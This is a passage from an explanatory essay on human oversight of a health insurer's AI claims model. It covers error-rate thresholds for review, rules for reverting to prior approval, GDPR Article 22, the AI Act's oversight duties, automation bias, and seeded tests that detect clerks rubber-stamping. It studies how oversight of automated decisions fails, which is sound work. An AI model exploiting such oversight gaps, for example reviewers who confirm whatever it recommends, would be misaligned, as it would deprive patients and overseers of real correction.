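At a 70% catch rate, the break-even error rate for a $5 review is about 1.8%. Eight errors in the first 1,000 bills would put the upper limit on the error rate at about 1.4%, so one day's results could be enough to show that it is below break-even. The insurer should still wait several weeks, because one day's bills may not include every large clinic or type of treatment. It can then pay 5% of the bills after a short hold, during which a clerk can stop them, and increase the share in stages. The trigger continues to send risky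 bills for approval.

The same rule requires far more evidence when losses are high. If an error in a payment costs $50,000, a $5 review breaks even at an error rate of about 0.014%. Showing that the rate is lower takes 21,000 payments without an error, or 210 days at 100 a day, and the supplier may well have replaced the model by then. Such payments will usually stay at prior approval because nobody can gather enough evidence to move them.

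The insurer should tighten oversight on much weaker evidence than it needs to loosen it. If an alarm turns out to be false, a week of unnecessary approvals costs $35,000. If it is real and 10% of the dental bills are wrong, the insurer loses $40,000 a day. These events should therefore reverse a step without waiting for a full investigation:

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| One error causes severe or irreversible harm | Prior approval for that kind of decision, from the same day |
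| Audit errors in one group reach the alarm level | Prior approval for that group until somebody finds the cause |
| Nobody has completed the audit sample for a week | Back one step, because the current error rate is unknown |
| Reviewers' catch rate falls below break-even | Repair the review itself, by changing the workload, the screen or the staff |

The last response differs because sending more bills to reviewers who miss most errors would achieve little. Going back to approval also requires 12 to 13 full-time clerks, because reading 1,000 bills a day takes 100 hours, and those clerks may have moved to other work. The insurer can keep some clerks in practice by rotating them through the audits, but it also needs a fallback for the first days, such as paying only bills below a low fixed limit and holding the rest.

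After a model update, the count of clean cases goes back to zero, because those cases are evidence about the old model. The insurer needn't repeat all the work, though, because it can run the new model on bills auditors have already verified and compare the outputs with the known answers, which takes almost no staff time. If the new model does poorly, the insurer has reason to reject the update. Good results justify shortening the period of prior approval but not skipping it, since the old bills don't include the newest letter formats and the supplier may have used some of those bills in training. The insurer also needs a contract that bars the supplier from changing the model without notice, because otherwise it may keep counting clean cases for a model it no longer uses.

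## Legal duties and reasons for a human decision beyond catching errors

Suppose the insurer's audits show that the model gets 2% of refusals wrong, and that clerks deciding the same claims without it would get 4% wrong. With 590 refusals a day, that is about 12 wrongly refused patients instead of 24. An insurer that cared only about accuracy would stop asking clerks to decide refusals, but there are other reasons to involve a person, and in some places the law requires it.

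### What a person adds to a more accurate model

Accountability is the most familiar reason to have a human make a decision, but a person can be accountable for a decision without making it. An insurer can discipline a careless clerk, and a court can question the clerk under oath. No penalty would deter a model, and the reasons it generates for a refusal may have little to do with how it reached the decision. However, the law can hold the insurer liable for whatever its software does, and the insurer can make a named manager accountable for the model's error rate. This may work better than blaming clerks, because the manager can change the model.

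A second reason is that the patient should get a hearing. The patient with the knee operation might explain that the "occasional knee pain" of 2019 was a bruise from a fall. Auditors who read only the file would have scored the refusal as correct, so the model's 2% error rate leaves out mistakes that only the patient could reveal. A language model could also take the patient's statement and change its answer, so correcting these mistakes doesn't require a person. But many people think a hearing shows respect only if somebody who understands what is at stake has listened, and if they are right, greater accuracy can't replace that.

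People can also use discretion in cases the rule-makers did not foresee. Suppose the policy requires patients to claim within 90 days, and one patient spent 100 days in a coma. A model that refuses the claim has applied the policy correctly, but a clerk with enough authority could waive the deadline. The insurer can add an exception for comas, but it can't write exceptions for situations nobody has thought of. However, clerks may be more generous to patients who argue well, so the insurer should have clerks record their reasons and should compare how they treat similar cases.

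Legitimacy concerns who has the right to decide. It matters most for courts and public agencies, because people can't opt out of their power. Even an accurate risk score doesn't give its supplier the authority to detain anyone. Legitimacy is a weaker reason to require a human decision at an insurer, whose customers agreed to a contract, although a patient can't easily change insurers halfway through treatment.

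These reasons have to outweigh the harm from additional errors. If clerks took over the refusals completely, 12 more patients a day would receive a wrong decision, and those patients also have a claim to fair treatment. Much depends on whether the insurer can provide a hearing and some discretion while keeping the model's accuracy.

### A human decision or an appeal to a person

A right to a human decision means that a refusal can't take effect until a person has made it. A right to appeal lets the refusal take effect but allows the patient to have a person reconsider it. They call for different designs:

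| | Human decision | Appeal to a person |
|---|---|---|
| When a person looks | Before every refusal | Afterwards, if the patient asks |
| What the insurer must build | A gate, with time and authority to decide otherwise | Notice, reasons, an easy way to object and a reviewer who can reverse the refusal |
| Who benefits | Every patient | Patients who object |
| How it usually fails | Clerks confirm whatever the model recommends | Patients don't appeal, or the reversal comes too late |

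Suppose a quarter of the 12 wrongly refused patients appeal, and the reviewer corrects all three mistakes. The other nine remain without their money. Clerks who catch 70% of the errors beforehand would stop about eight wrong refusals and leave four. But an appeal reviewer can spend half an hour with each patient who objects, which the insurer could not afford for all 590.

A human decision is better when a later reversal can't undo the harm, as with urgent treatment or detention. It is also better when the people affected are unlikely to appeal because they are very ill or don't know about the decision. For a late refund of $60, an appeal is usually enough.

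An appeal also requires reasons that the patient can dispute. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that people can't challenge an unfair or wrong decision if they don't know how the company reached it. The knee patient can answer a letter that quotes the 2019 note, but not one that says only "Your claim does not meet our criteria."

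### When a score counts as a decision

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, contains both kinds of right. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must include its own suitable safeguards.

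The leading judgment on Article 22 is *Case C‑634/21* (2023), from the CJEU, the EU's highest court. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her. It disclosed her score and roughly how it calculated scores, but withheld the details as a trade secret and argued that its customers made the actual decisions.

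The CJEU held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a consumer's loan application in almost all cases when the score was low. A narrower reading would have left a gap in the law. SCHUFA would not have had to explain the score because it had not made the decision, and the bank could not have explained it because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The CJEU also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so a company can break it even if nobody complains.

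The judgment concerned a score that one company passed to another, so it did not settle what happens when a clerk confirms a recommendation from the insurer's own model. But by the same reasoning, a court could find that the model makes the decision if the insurer's clerks confirm nearly everything. Europe's data protection authorities already say in their guidance that a token gesture doesn't count as human involvement. British law now has a similar test. Under the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 22A*, anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision came from profiling, the automated evaluation of a person.

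The insurer can test whether the clerks' review is a formality by planting wrong refusals in their queue. This gives better evidence than a high rate of agreement, because clerks should usually agree with a model that is right 98% of the time. If they confirm most of the planted refusals, the insurer is paying for reviews that neither catch errors nor provide much legal protection.

Article 22 also bars automated decisions that rely on health data unless the person has explicitly consented or a law permits them for reasons of substantial public interest, with suitable safeguards in both cases. A health insurer therefore can't rely on the contract exception alone to automate a decision on a medical claim. The restriction applies to approvals as well as refusals, so the 9,000 small payments may need a legal basis too. German law provides one by allowing fully automated insurance decisions that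 grant the customer's request, even if they use health data. It has no such exception for refusals, apart from some disputes over fixed medical fees.

These rules may change. The European Commission proposed amending Article 22 in a wider package called the Digital Omnibus, but a draft from the member states' governments appears to drop the amendment, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. EACCNY, a transatlantic chamber of commerce, notes that the existing rules stay in force until the governments and the European Parliament agree on a final text.

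Since January 2025, California law has prohibited health insurers from letting software deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may make that decision, after considering the patient's own history and circumstances. Unlike the GDPR, the law has no exception for patients who consent to automation. But it is narrower, because it doesn't cover refusals for other reasons, such as a missed deadline.

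### Oversight duties in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act bases human oversight duties on a system's purpose rather than on the individual decision. The duties apply to uses the Act classes as high-risk, such as evaluating people's eligibility for public benefits. The Act divides them between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it.

According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The provider must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, the only cognitive bias that the Act mentions. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with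 possible exceptions for police and border authorities.

Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. They must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and tell people when it makes or helps make decisions about them. For many high-risk uses, people also have a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, according to the European Commission's *Article 86* page.

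The Act does not explicitly require deployers to oversee their systems. *Human oversight of AI systems*, a legal commentary published by In Principle, calls this an essential defect. Read literally, Article 26 specifies only who should carry out the oversight. The commentary argues that the duty exists anyway, because deployers must follow the provider's instructions, which have to describe the oversight measures. This reading is more sensible, since otherwise providers would have to build controls that deployers had no duty to use.

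None of these design and staffing duties applies yet. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed them because technical standards and national supervision were late. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

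The insurer's refusals will probably remain outside these duties even then. The Act lists life and health insurance as high-risk, but the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) describe this category as risk assessment and pricing. According to the Commission's *Essential Services* page, the category excludes systems that check whether a health insurance claim is valid or how much to pay. Yet a system that flags suspicious applications for public sickness benefits is high-risk, even if a case handler investigates every flag. The patient's protection can therefore depend on whether a public authority or a private insurer pays, although a refusal may do just as much harm. For the private insurer in the EU, the GDPR matters more than the Act.

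### Who takes the blame

A legal requirement for oversight can make things worse if the overseers can't do the job. In 2022, Ben Green, who ran the experiments on risk scores with Chen, reviewed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. He argued that most people can't perform the oversight these policies require, and that the policies therefore give agencies a false sense of security, which makes it easier to adopt flawed systems. He also argued that they let agencies and suppliers shift responsibility to frontline staff.

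The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, the nearest human operator may absorb the blame, which protects the system and its makers. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but operators thought it was closed because they relied on a control panel light that showed only whether the system had sent the command to close it. Many accounts still blamed the operators.

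The Uber crash in Tempe partly fits the same pattern. Prosecutors charged the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, but found no basis for charging the company. She was partly to blame because she had been looking at her phone, but she had not chosen the working conditions that the NTSB criticised.

A clerk at the insurer who signs 80 refusals a day could end up in the same position. If one leads to a lawsuit, the file will contain the clerk's name and nothing about the workload or what the screen showed. The insurer could make blame fairer by recording what the clerk saw and how many claims were waiting, and by naming the manager who set the targets.

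Green proposes that an agency first justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it before the agency adopts the system. Reviewers stopped 13.6% of bad actions in one experiment and 60% in another, so the claim that people can't oversee algorithms is too broad. Green's proposal doesn't depend on that claim, and such varied results are a good reason to ask for evidence about each system. Agencies should also provide evidence about the process the algorithm would replace. Otherwise, they may keep clerks who make twice as many mistakes as the algorithm would.

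### Can institutions make oversight work?

Johann Laux, who with Baum developed the distinction between gates and switches, is more optimistic. Laux accepts that overseers may lack competence or have the wrong incentives, but argues that institutions should plan for this, as democracies do when they limit terms of office and let courts review officials. For AI oversight, that means written justifications, rotating auditors, group decisions, separate bodies that check each other, a right to complain, and openness about how the system works.

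The insurer could adopt several of these ideas by having auditors report to someone outside the claims department, rotating them every two years and publishing how often appeals succeed. Laux acknowledges that each measure has drawbacks. Rotation removes auditors just as they become experienced, and groups can amplify mistakes as well as correct them.

The principles come from democratic theory rather than from experiments on reviewers, and some of the experimental evidence is discouraging. In Skitka's flight simulation, a second crew member made no detectable difference. Laux and Green therefore disagree less than they first seem to, because better institutions may make oversight effective, but someone still has to test whether they do.

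The AI Act makes such tests hard to require. An inspector can easily check that a stop button exists and that staff attended a course, but the Act sets no minimum catch rate. The duty to make overseers aware of automation bias is especially hard to enforce, as *Automation bias in the AI Act* discusses. The paper also argues that the Act, by focusing on providers, deals poorly with bias caused by design and context. A provider can put a warning on the screen, but the deployer decides how many cases each clerk must finish. Awareness may not help much, since doctors with 20 hours of AI training still followed wrong advice.

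Regulators could ask deployers for the results of seeded tests and the staff's workload during them. This would work for misread amounts and misapplied deadlines. For judgment calls, where no answer is clearly wrong, they could instead ask how much decisions change when staff don't see the model's recommendation. Neither test shows whether patients got a fair hearing, so an inspector would also have to read some appeals.

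### A refusal that isn't worth reviewing

Under the cost rule, a patient's refused $400 claim with a 0.5% chance of error isn't worth a $5 review, but the patient's rights under Article 22 don't depend on that calculation.

If the insurer operates in the EU, it can comply either by having a clerk really decide each refusal or by automating refusals under one of the exceptions and having a person review them on request. The second option is hard to use for medical claims because consent must be freely given, and a patient who must agree to automation before the insurer will consider the claim has little choice. Unless national law provides another basis, the insurer should keep having clerks decide these refusals.

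With the new refusal screen, 590 reviews cost $4,425 a day. If 2% of the recommended refusals are wrong and each error costs $400, clerks who catch 70% of the errors prevent about $3,300 of loss a day, before counting any wrongful overrides. The insurer pays the remaining $1,100 or so, about $1.90 per refusal, to give every refused patient a human decision. Patients need not give up the model's accuracy in exchange, because these clerks have the model's help, unlike clerks who decide alone.

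The knee patient should also be able to appeal, because the first clerk decided only from documents. The refusal letter should quote the policy clause and the 2019 note, state that a model made a recommendation, and give a number to call. PANELFIT's *Right to obtain human intervention on the part of the controller*, guidance from an EU-funded project, says that a reviewer needs the authority to change the decision and should assess all the relevant data, including anything the patient adds. A second clerk who hasn't seen the recommendation could phone the patient, hear about the fall and ask the surgeon to confirm it. If the surgeon does, the clerk pays the claim and records the refusal as an error, which the audit of the file would have missed.
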